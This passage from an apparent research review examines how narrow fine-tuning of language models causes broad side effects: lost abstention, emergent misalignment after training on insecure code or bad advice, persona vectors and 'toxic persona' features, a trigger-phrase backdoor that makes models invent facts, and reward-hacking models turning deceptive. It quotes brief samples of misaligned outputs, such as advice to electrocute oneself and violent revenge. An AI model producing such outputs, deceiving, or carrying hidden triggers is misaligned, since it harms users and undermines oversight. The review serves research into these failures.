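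A model could learn from this to be vague about everything, which would resemble a higher threshold. To check, Ellinger and Groh compared the trained models with versions of the original answers cut down to one fixed level of detail, such as the year. A correct answer earned up to 1 point, depending on how specific it was, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1. The three smaller models scored higher than the best fixed level on both dates and places, although the smallest model's gain on dates was negligible. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, scored lower on both.

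The habit also carried over to new material. The researchers tested the models on four kinds of question absent from training, SimpleQA, and questions about common misconceptions. In every case, the trained model was more likely to give a less specific answer when the original model's confidence had been low. The link varied widely in strength, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 11.26. If a model became less specific on 10% of high-confidence questions, it would do so on about 13% of low-confidence questions at the lowest ratio and 56% at the highest.

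These models learned to base how much detail they gave on how confident they were, and they did this on new subjects too. If they had only become equally vague about everything, the ratio would be about 1. The link between confidence and detail remained after the researchers controlled for how detailed the original answers were, though it was less certain for common misconceptions. These results don't show that the models' confidence became a better guide to which answers were right.

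The training had an unwanted side effect on Gemma, which often gave wrong answers to new kinds of question where it had previously abstained. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 25% to 36%, counting correct but less specific answers as right. But when Ellinger and Groh compared the two models' replies, ranking an abstention above a wrong answer, the original model's reply ranked higher 47% of the time and the trained model's only 14%. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the original model's reply ranked higher, it had abstained and the trained model had answered wrongly.

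The researchers suggest that requiring only 80% agreement may have encouraged the model to answer despite real disagreement among its samples. The additional training questions are another possible cause. Ellinger and Groh left out any that the model could not answer even in broad terms, so that part of the data contained no refusals. Gemma may have learned both to be less specific when unsure and to always answer questions of this kind.

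## How far does emergent misalignment resemble this?

In both emergent misalignment and the loss of abstention, narrow training changes a model's replies on subjects the training didn't cover. The causes look different, though. Broad misalignment usually follows training on harmful or careless answers, whereas models have stopped abstaining after training on true, harmless facts.

### Insecure code

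Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the fine-tuned model's answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves and suggestions of violence as a way to make quick cash.

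The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of replies to the eight questions were misaligned. The effect varied a lot between questions. When asked for its wish, the model had an average alignment score of 65.9 out of 100, compared with 98.0 for a copy trained on secure code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the scores were 91.4 and 93.5.

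The copy trained on secure code is the main control. Only 0.2% of its replies were misaligned, so training on code does not by itself cause the effect. In another dataset, the user asks for the same insecure code for an educational purpose. Domingues and colleagues list this dataset as a control rather than among the 41 reported to cause emergent misalignment, which suggests that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. How the behavior spreads between tasks remains unclear, according to Nature Asia.

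### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

If every training example gives bad financial advice, the rules "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about finance" fit the data equally well. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of solution in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* and found the general one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability (reported in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). An efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits after a small disturbance to them.

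An invented example shows how efficiency can favor the general rule. Suppose fine-tuning changes the score of a bad answer by

change in score = *b* + *w* × *t*

where *b* applies to every question, *w* applies only to finance, and *t* is how strongly the model marks a question as financial. Let *t* be 0.5 for the training questions and 0 for everything else, and suppose the model needs a change of 4 to fit its training data.

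| Solution | *b* | *w* | Change on finance | Change elsewhere | Size of weight change, √(*b*² + *w*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8.0 |
| general | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| smallest possible | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Ordinary training that starts from zero reaches the last row, because each step moves *b* twice as far as *w*. Four fifths of the change then carries over to questions unrelated to finance. The narrow solution exists, but nothing in the training data pushes the model toward it.

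Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, and compared runs that fitted the advice about equally well. None was meaningfully better aligned on other questions. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result, but the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule is a mild intervention.

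"Always answer" may be easier to learn than "answer only these questions" for the same reason. In the formula, the score of any answer over a refusal would replace the score of a bad answer, and contracts would replace finance. Training on contracts alone would then make the model more likely to answer questions on any subject. This is only an analogy, since Soligo and colleagues studied harmful advice, not abstention. It fits Shen and colleagues' finding that adding refusals to the training data worked, because examples of declining other questions penalize a large *b*. But a real test would require comparing the size and stability of the narrow and general solutions, which those experiments did not do.

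### Eight behaviors measured separately

Researchers usually summarize emergent misalignment in one number, the share of misaligned replies to a short list of questions. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that scores eight behaviors separately: hallucination, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

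The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. The datasets include insecure code, wrong advice about cars, careers and law, flawed mathematics, flattery, and invented facts. Twelve of them have a matched control with the same questions but good answers. The test has 3,202 questions, but the researchers excluded those on the same subject as a model's training dataset. Two other language models judged ten replies to each remaining question.

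For each behavior, the researchers report

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

which is the share of the remaining room for misconduct that fine-tuning used up. Ministral-3-14B, for example, gave false answers at a rate of 30.5% before fine-tuning and about 50.5 points more afterwards. Dividing 0.505 by 0.695 gives about 0.73.

| Model | Hallucination shift | Rise in hallucination rate (points) | Deception shift | Change in capability (points) |
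|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.730 | 50.5 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.406 | 33.4 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 20.1 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.271 | 15.3 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.262 | 18.7 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.200 | 14.0 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.003 | 0.2 | 0.005 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.425 | +0.3 |

These are averages over the datasets that left enough test questions, which for hallucination was ten datasets. The controls barely changed, with an average hallucination shift of 0.029, compared with 0.254 for the models trained on bad answers. The effect therefore comes from the answers, not from the subject or the format.

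Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive without hallucinating more. The deception questions pressure a model to deny a fact, and Gemma did so 70.3% of the time even before fine-tuning. Its shift of 0.425 therefore corresponds to a rise of only 12.3 points, still far more than the 0.1 points for hallucination. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed in any respect. Its design is unusual, and the researchers suspect that LoRA left too much of the network untouched to have its normal effect.

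One of the 13 datasets consists of about 5,000 questions with made-up answers. After training on it, Llama-3.3-70B had a hallucination shift of 0.974 on subjects absent from the training data, although only 23 test questions remained for this check. The training also affected other behaviors, with an average shift of 0.31 across the eight models on the five that had enough questions left (deception, discrimination, abuse, hostility to humans and dangerous content). Training on made-up answers therefore led to more than the guessing Schulman warned of, but these answers were deliberately false, unlike the new facts in most of the abstention experiments.

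*One trait or eight?* The trait account would lead one to expect the eight behaviors to move together, and to a large extent they do. A single pattern, in which all eight rise or fall at once, accounts for 77.5% of the variation. The researchers also calculated an effective number of dimensions, which is 1 if everything moves together and 8 if each behavior moves independently:

effective dimensions = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of variation)

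The largest share contributes 0.775², or about 0.60, and the others add very little, so the result is 1.63. Most of the rest concerns deception and help with weapons.

The tendency of the eight scores to rise together is weaker evidence for a shared trait than it appears. The researchers first subtracted each dataset's average, so the remaining variation is between models trained on the same data. Some models respond more to fine-tuning than others, as the contrast between Ministral and Qwen3.8 shows, and that alone would make all eight scores rise together. The models' profiles also differ in ways that a single score doesn't capture. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of 0.00 on those questions across the eight models,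 but it still produced a discrimination shift of 0.18.

### What the hallucination score leaves out

Domingues and colleagues calculate EMERGE's hallucination rate as the share of false answers among replies that are not refusals, so the rate does not measure willingness to guess.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its error rate on the questions it attempts is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If it stops declining and gets 15 of those 20 questions right, the rate is still 25% (25 out of 100). If it gets all 20 wrong, the rate rises to 40%. But the rate would also reach 40% if the model kept declining those 20 questions and gave wrong answers to 12 others because it could no longer recall the facts (32 out of 80). A higher rate can therefore come from guessing, from recall loss or from false answers to questions the model could have answered correctly.

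The researchers report how often each model refused, and the changes in refusal rate ranged from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 3.8. Each rate covers all eight behaviors, so it combines refusals to help build weapons with refusals to answer factual questions.

The researchers conclude that the difference in capability between models trained on bad answers and their controls is too small to explain the gap in hallucination. The models trained on bad answers lost only 1.36 points of capability on average, while the controls gained 0.14. Across all the fine-tuned models, the link between capability and hallucination was weak, with a correlation of −0.27. Lost capability could still account for part of the rise, as Ministral had both the largest hallucination shift and the largest drop in capability.

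Their capability tests cover science questions, school mathematics and following instructions, so a model might forget many individual facts without doing much worse on them. The matched controls don't fully settle this. A model can often already give a good answer to an ordinary question, but a wrong answer is usually new to it. The two kinds of training therefore differ in how much unfamiliar material they contain as well as in how well the model behaves, and unfamiliar material damages recall.

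The controls were trained on good answers to thousands of ordinary questions, so asking them about imaginary sports and companies could also help provide the missing test of constant answering.

### Misalignment often comes late

To find out when misalignment appears, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on secure and insecure code. They saved a copy of each model about every five steps and had each copy complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun.

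Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two training runs, and three other models did so in one. In each of these seven runs, which lasted about 40 steps, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint that was not significantly less aligned than its secure counterpart. These checkpoints came from steps 8 to 36 and had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned the whole task by step 8.

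The researchers used the same method to study truthfulness, which they measured with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice. The table shows how often stopping training early avoided the harm while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned of the task.

| Training data | Harm | Affected cases | Avoided by stopping early |
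|---|---|---|---|
| insecure code | misalignment | 7 | 5 |
| insecure code | lost truthfulness | 13 | 11 |
| medical advice | misalignment | 12 | 0 |
| medical advice | lost truthfulness | 6 | 4 |

Every model trained on dangerous medical advice became misaligned, on average only 38.6% of the way through training. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training and the test, since advice that endangers patients is closer than insecure code to questions about harm and safety. In a few runs, the loss of truthfulness also couldn't be separated from learning the task. One Llama model became less truthful before it had measurably learned to write insecure code.

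"Avoided" may be too strong, because a difference too small to be significant isn't necessarily zero. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early apparently hid some of the change without preventing it. OpenAI does not release intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so for that model the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

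Stopping training early sacrifices more of the intended learning when the aim is to teach new facts. A model trained on insecure code has usually learned the task by the time misalignment appears. In Gekhman and colleagues' model, stopping early enough to protect recall left most of the new facts unlearned.

For abstention, the medical experiment may be the better comparison. Training on question-and-answer pairs directly teaches a model to answer, just as training on reckless medical advice directly teaches it to endanger people. If harm appears early because it overlaps with what is being trained, stopping training early should do little to preserve abstention. Pletenev and colleagues' model lost three quarters of its refusals after learning one fact, which fits this prediction, but they tested it only at the end of training. Repeating Schreiber and Goldstein's checks with unanswerable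 questions would show whether a model learns the new material before it stops abstaining.

Loss of truthfulness was also partly independent of misalignment. Of the 15 runs on insecure code that showed at least one of these problems, only five showed both. A model can therefore become less truthful without becoming misaligned, or the reverse, which is hard to explain if a single disposition toward good conduct controls both.

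### A sceptical reading

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the broad effect is ordinary generalization and can be predicted from the original model before any fine-tuning, although the word "emergent" in the studies so far suggests that it is surprising.

They took 822 user requests that a malicious assistant could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each request, they measured how far its representation in the original model lay from the center of the training data:

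distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the request and the average training prompt

They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and scored how malicious the replies were. Requests closer to the training data tended to get more malicious replies. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that maliciousness always fell as distance increased. In the original models it was only −0.07.

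Format mattered too, and changing it while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In one example, the researchers turned a question about giving blood into a request for a short program that returns the same bad advice. Wording also mattered more than meaning in Dang and colleagues' tests of recall.

Li and colleagues also question whether all misaligned models share one internal direction, meaning an average difference in activity between their misaligned and ordinary replies. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial training were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical training and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned replies from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from it instead raised them to 15.28%.

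Finally, they compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to act evil, to test the view that fine-tuning gives a model a new character. With the instruction, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.08, close to zero, but the four models differed widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

The evidence on distance is stronger, but it has limits. For three of the four training datasets, the requests closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which gave the model more room to misbehave. Adding a few random tokens to a question could also change the average malice of the replies by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, and these changes had almost no correlation with distance.

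More importantly, a model could have become more malicious everywhere and still show it most on requests that resemble its training. In the invented example about finance, *b* produces the general part of the change, *w* produces the part that depends on similarity, and the smallest solution contains both. The correlation shows that similarity matters, but not how much misalignment would remain on the most distant requests.

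Some evidence does point to a component that survives across kinds of training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2% and raised its rate of misaligned replies from zero to 40.7%. The researchers had already found a direction for honesty in the original model, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations. This raised the honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, and reduced the rate of misaligned replies to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

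The old direction therefore still controlled honesty after the training, much as Shi and colleagues' probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. But honesty ended well above its original level while half of the misalignment remained, so the intervention evidently increased honesty in general rather than simply reversing the effects of the training.

### Likenesses and differences

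| Question | Learning new facts | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| What does the training contain? | facts that may be true and harmless | usually harmful, false or careless answers |
| How far does the effect reach? | from contracts to imaginary sports | from code or finance to violence and deception |
| Does similarity matter? | strongly for recall, less clearly for abstention | strongly, in both content and format |
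| How much training does it take? | ten facts ended refusals in one model | usually thousands of examples, occasionally a few hundred |
| When does it appear? | recall loss comes as the model memorizes new facts | often after the model has learned the task |
| Does an earlier internal signal survive? | yes, in a model trained on real questions | yes, for honesty in one model |

The difference in the first row matters most because it affects what one can infer about the cause. A model trained on insecure code or dangerous advice could be learning something about the kind of assistant that gives such answers. A correct statement about a French town doesn't obviously teach a model anything similar about the assistant. If training on true, harmless facts can stop a model from abstaining, then a model doesn't have to learn bad conduct to become worse at admitting ignorance.

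The distinction between the two kinds of data is slightly blurred. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from an online forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. People wrote these answers, and readers judged the upvoted ones to be good, so bad conduct in the data can't be the whole explanation.

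Emergent misalignment and the loss of abstention may both come from forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can erode a model's earlier safety training, which lets patterns from pre-training return. They compared alignment scores question by question between misaligned models and the corresponding models before any chat training. On 320 questions about harm, the scores were correlated in most cases, but only moderately (0.30 on average). The same erosion could remove a chat model's habit of saying "I don't know". That would explain why fine-tuning on harmless facts is enough to end abstention, while more extreme misconduct seems to need training examples that point toward it.

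## Is readiness to guess part of a model's character?

Readiness to invent facts can behave like a character trait. A model trained on replies from an assistant that makes up medical facts also makes up facts about cars and careers. A model can also stop admitting ignorance after it learns true facts, but it is less clear that this happens for the same reason, since nothing in those facts is made up.

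### Inferring a character from its answers

Researchers call a character that a model can play a "persona". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Working out who is speaking makes a text easier to predict, so pre-training on many people's writing should teach a model many characters. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the persona selection model, a theory in which chat training then makes one of these characters, the helpful assistant, the default.

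On the persona account, fine-tuning makes a character more likely if that character would have given the training answers. The inference resembles Bayes' rule. For two characters, A and B,

odds of B after training = odds of B before training × (chance that B gives the training answers ÷ chance that A does)

Suppose that A, the default assistant, declines 40% of obscure questions, that B answers all of them, and that the odds of B start at 1 to 99. Each obscure question with an answer multiplies those odds by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. Ten such questions raise the probability of B from 1% to 63%, and twenty raise it above 99%. (The numbers are invented, and a model doesn't literally do this calculation.)

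A character inferred this way would answer questions on every subject, so the account explains why Pletenev and colleagues' model lost all its refusals after learning ten facts. But it also implies that easy questions should have no effect, because A and B would both answer them. In the same experiment, training on a single new fact left some refusals, and adding ten facts the model already knew removed them. Either the model infers characters more crudely than Bayes' rule prescribes, or something else reduced its refusals.

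There is good evidence that models learn characters before chat training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for internal directions for four traits in checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They could extract directions within the first 0.22% of pre-training, although humor developed much later than evil. Directions from these early checkpoints could still change the behavior of the finished chat model. The four traits did not include hallucination.

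A model can also transfer traits from other characters to the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about humans. In one set of stories, friendly and helpful characters talked about crows in response to a trigger, and the assistant began to do the same.

### How researchers measure a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in their 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. They focused on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

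To compute a vector, researchers write one set of instructions that asks for the trait and another that asks for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both. Another model then scores the replies, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or don't behave as instructed. At a chosen layer, they average the model's activity over the remaining replies and subtract:

*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

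*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the same procedure for hallucination, using Chen and colleagues' instructions.

To measure how fine-tuning changed the trait, researchers find how far the model's activity moved along this direction:

shift = (average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before) · *v* ÷ |*v*|

Suppose activity consists of only two numbers, which average (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. Then *v* is (2, 0). If fine-tuning moves the average on neutral questions from (1.2, 0.8) to (1.8, 2.0), the shift along *v* is 0.6. The larger change in the second number doesn't count, because it is unrelated to the trait as the instructions defined it.

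According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues showed that such vectors can predict and control the personality changes that follow narrow fine-tuning. Researchers can make the prediction before training by running the training data through the original model and measuring how strongly the data aligns with the vector. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes this as a way to identify data that will bring out a particular persona.

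*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on false answers in four domains and measured how they shifted along eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism shifted most, and more so when the answers were more wrong. The same three traits were already visible when the original model processed the training data. This is consistent with a model learning to state things it doesn't believe. A new fact about an unfamiliar company doesn't contradict anything the model believes, so the result may not extend to training on the facts that ended abstention.

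Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers call this steering. Beckmann and Butlin point out that fine-tuning can do the same thing. A LoRA adapter can learn to add the same list of numbers to the model's activity for every question. If that list is a multiple of *v*, training has permanently steered the model, and its behavior should change on every subject.

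This suggests preventing an unwanted trait by adding its vector during fine-tuning and removing the vector afterwards. While the vector supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change to produce it. Chen and Arditi recommended this "preventative steering" over subtracting the vector later because it lowers scores on a general knowledge test less. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested it with the sycophancy and hallucination vectors on three models and found that it still changed how the models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait. The refusal tests were about safety, so they don't show whether the models would keep saying "I don't know".

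### Villains and satirists

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for personas without choosing the traits in advance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

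The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Several of the other features correspond to sarcasm, satire or bad advice given as a joke.

Wang and colleagues explain the spread much as the persona account does. A misaligned character from pre-training makes the wrong training answers more probable, so training strengthens that character along with its other habits. References to a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models after reinforcement learning had rewarded them for insecure code.

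Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning also suppressed features for the assistant's identity. That could matter for abstention, because chat training taught the model to admit ignorance when playing the assistant.

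The toxic persona doesn't seem to be the source of false answers, however. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors. Steering with the satire feature did increase them, but a satirist says false things on purpose, which is different from answering without knowing.

In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and hallucinated more, but did not become broadly misaligned. One such model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active, so the feature can reveal a change that the test misses. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while visible misalignment required between 25% and 75%.

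After insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 35 steps of training on correct health advice reduced its misalignment to 0.5%. Training on secure code did slightly better. If the insecure code had changed a general disposition, one would expect training on an unrelated subject to repair it this quickly. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so some of the damage was specific to the task.

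### An assistant that makes things up

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of whether hallucination is a trait. They treat character as a hidden variable that a model could acquire from narrow data and that then controls how it responds across many subjects.

GPT-5 answered 6,000 user questions on each of three subjects (health, careers and car maintenance) in the role of an evil, a sycophantic or a "hallucinating" assistant. For the hallucinating role, it was told to produce "confident fabrications" and disregard the truth. When a user asked about ankle discomfort after cold showers, for example, it diagnosed "Thermal Vascular Dysrhythmia" and recommended enchanted copper anklets.

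The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on one character and one subject at a time. In both models, the hallucinating character also appeared on the other subjects, and more strongly than the evil character did.

Su and colleagues measured this with a trait score from 0 to 100. A judge model reads each reply and gives every possible score *s* a probability *p*(*s*). The trait score is the weighted average

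trait score = Σ *s* × *p*(*s*) ÷ Σ *p*(*s*)

If the judge assigns 50% probability to a score of 80, 30% to a score of 60 and the rest to something other than a number, the result is (40 + 18) ÷ 0.8, or 72.5. If the total probability on numbers is below 25%, the researchers discard the reply.

Under this last rule, a reply that declines to answer may drop out of the average, because the judge can also label a reply a refusal, and a confident label leaves little probability for the numbers. Suppose a model used to decline 80 of 100 questions and invent answers to the other 20, and now invents answers to all 100. Its trait score could stay the same, because the score measures how inventive the answers are and may not measure how often the model guesses.

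Su and colleagues also trained models on wrong advice without a personality, as a comparison for the evil character. Those models scored near zero for misalignment and lost accuracy on a general knowledge test, while the evil ones became much more misaligned and lost almost no accuracy. The researchers conclude that character spreads more readily than errors do. However, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment in GPT-4o after training on similar wrong answers, so the result evidently depends on the model. Su and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the hallucinating character.

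They also made the character conditional on a trigger phrase. They trained models on 500 replies in character to questions that began with the phrase, and on 500 ordinary replies to the same questions without it. The models then invented facts when the phrase was present and answered almost normally when it was absent. At least in this setup, a model can learn a habit of inventing facts and keep its ordinary behavior, which would be hard to explain if the habit came from damage to stored facts.

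The researchers analyzed the model's activity only for the evil character. Training examples that moved the activity further along the evil vector also led to more evil replies. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

### Harmless facts that point to a person

Training data can bring out a bad character without showing bad behavior. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about Adolf Hitler. Beckmann and Butlin report that these facts alone were enough to cause emergent misalignment. They also describe experiments in which facts about Hitler in a conversation pushed a chat model into an evil persona without any fine-tuning. In those cases the model must already have had the character, since its weights didn't change.

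This shows that harmless facts can change a model's behavior broadly, as they do when a model stops abstaining. But unlike the facts about Hitler, contracts between invented companies don't all concern one person. If those contracts suggest a character, it must be through the manner of the replies, which are short and confident, with no admissions of ignorance.

Training on Zheng and colleagues' news articles almost eliminated Llama's abstention, which is harder for the persona account to explain because the articles contained no questions or replies. The account can still explain the result if training made the model more like a reporter, who states facts and has no occasion to decline a question. An explanation this flexible needs an independent test, such as checking whether the model also took on a reporter's other habits.

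### Do models notice the change?

If fine-tuning changes a model's character, the model might be able to describe its new character. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions or write insecure code, without naming the behavior. The models could later describe what they had learned to do, as Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) recount in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*.

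Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether such descriptions track a model's behavior as training changes it and then reverses the change. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers, then on correct answers to the same questions. At each stage, they scored the harmfulness of the models' replies and asked the models to rate themselves on six pairs of traits, such as harmless or harmful and honest or dishonest. In one version of the self-rating, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait.

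On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of the models' replies rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on wrong answers, then fell to 0.43 after training on correct ones. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose from near zero to 0.62, then fell to 0.14. After the second round of training, the models rated themselves as much less harmful than their replies were. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt.

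The trivia-trained models might also have called themselves harmful simply because they had learned to answer questions wrongly, and "harmful" was the wrong answer before the training. This can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on insecure code also rated themselves worse, at 0.36 on average.

None of the six pairs concerns guessing. Honesty comes closest, but a model that sincerely gives its best guess isn't dishonest.

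*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models could predict their own behavior on nine sets of tasks. In one set, models predicted their accuracy on different subjects in a knowledge exam. The researchers compared these predictions with what models said about AI systems in general and with what other models said about themselves. The table shows how well each kind of prediction matched a model's actual accuracy across subjects.

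| Source of the prediction | Correlation with actual accuracy |
|---|---|
| the model, from a description of the task | 0.06 |
| the model, asked about AI in general, from a description | 0.10 |
| the model, shown the exam questions | 0.43 |
| the model, asked about AI in general, shown the questions | 0.40 |
| other models' predictions about themselves, shown the questions | 0.62 |
| other models' actual accuracy | 0.83 |

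The models' predictions show almost no knowledge specific to themselves. Here there was little such knowledge to have, because models find much the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model. But the results were similar on tasks where models differed far more. Models also predicted higher accuracy when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general.

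A model might still notice that it has changed overall, even if it can't say which subjects it does well on. The two studies measured different things. Vaugrante and colleagues also did not ask their models to rate AI systems in general. If the misaligned models would have called every AI system harmful, their self-ratings would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behavior. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to make such predictions, and they did better than other models trained on the same data. They also adjusted their predictions when their behavior changed. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The predictions improved only narrowly, and the training changed the models' behavior, so they were partly describing how they used to behave. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026)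 also reports gains from training but does not treat them as evidence of special access to a model's inner workings.

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on new facts and then asked it how often it makes up answers, though this would be easy to do. A model that had stopped answering "I don't know" might describe itself as always giving an answer, or still as the cautious assistant that chat training produced.

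### Inventing and guessing

The hallucination vector comes from instructions to make things up. A model can follow these instructions even when it knows the answer to a question, as GPT-5 presumably did when it prescribed copper anklets, so the vector may capture a style of fabrication rather than a judgement about knowledge. The judge in Su and colleagues' experiment used a better definition, in which a model hallucinates when it fabricates details "to appear knowledgeable when uncertain". But the judge saw only the question and the reply, so it couldn't tell whether the model had been uncertain.

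Two other sources give reason for caution about the label. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) includes a "hallucinating" direction among its seven trait directions, but treats them as measurements defined by a procedure, not as independent psychological assessments. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) argues for the overlap in its title by comparing a hallucination direction with one derived from creative short stories, using the difference between positive and negative film reviews as a control. If the overlap is large, subtracting the hallucination vector could make a model less imaginative without making it more aware of what it doesn't know.

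The vector could also reflect only a role the model plays when told to hallucinate. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such shallow roles from the deeper personas that emergent misalignment brings out. They cite experiments in which playing historical figures left a model's internal distinction between true and false largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. If fine-tuning changed the deeper persona, it could alter the model's sense of what is true, not just its willingness to say what is true.

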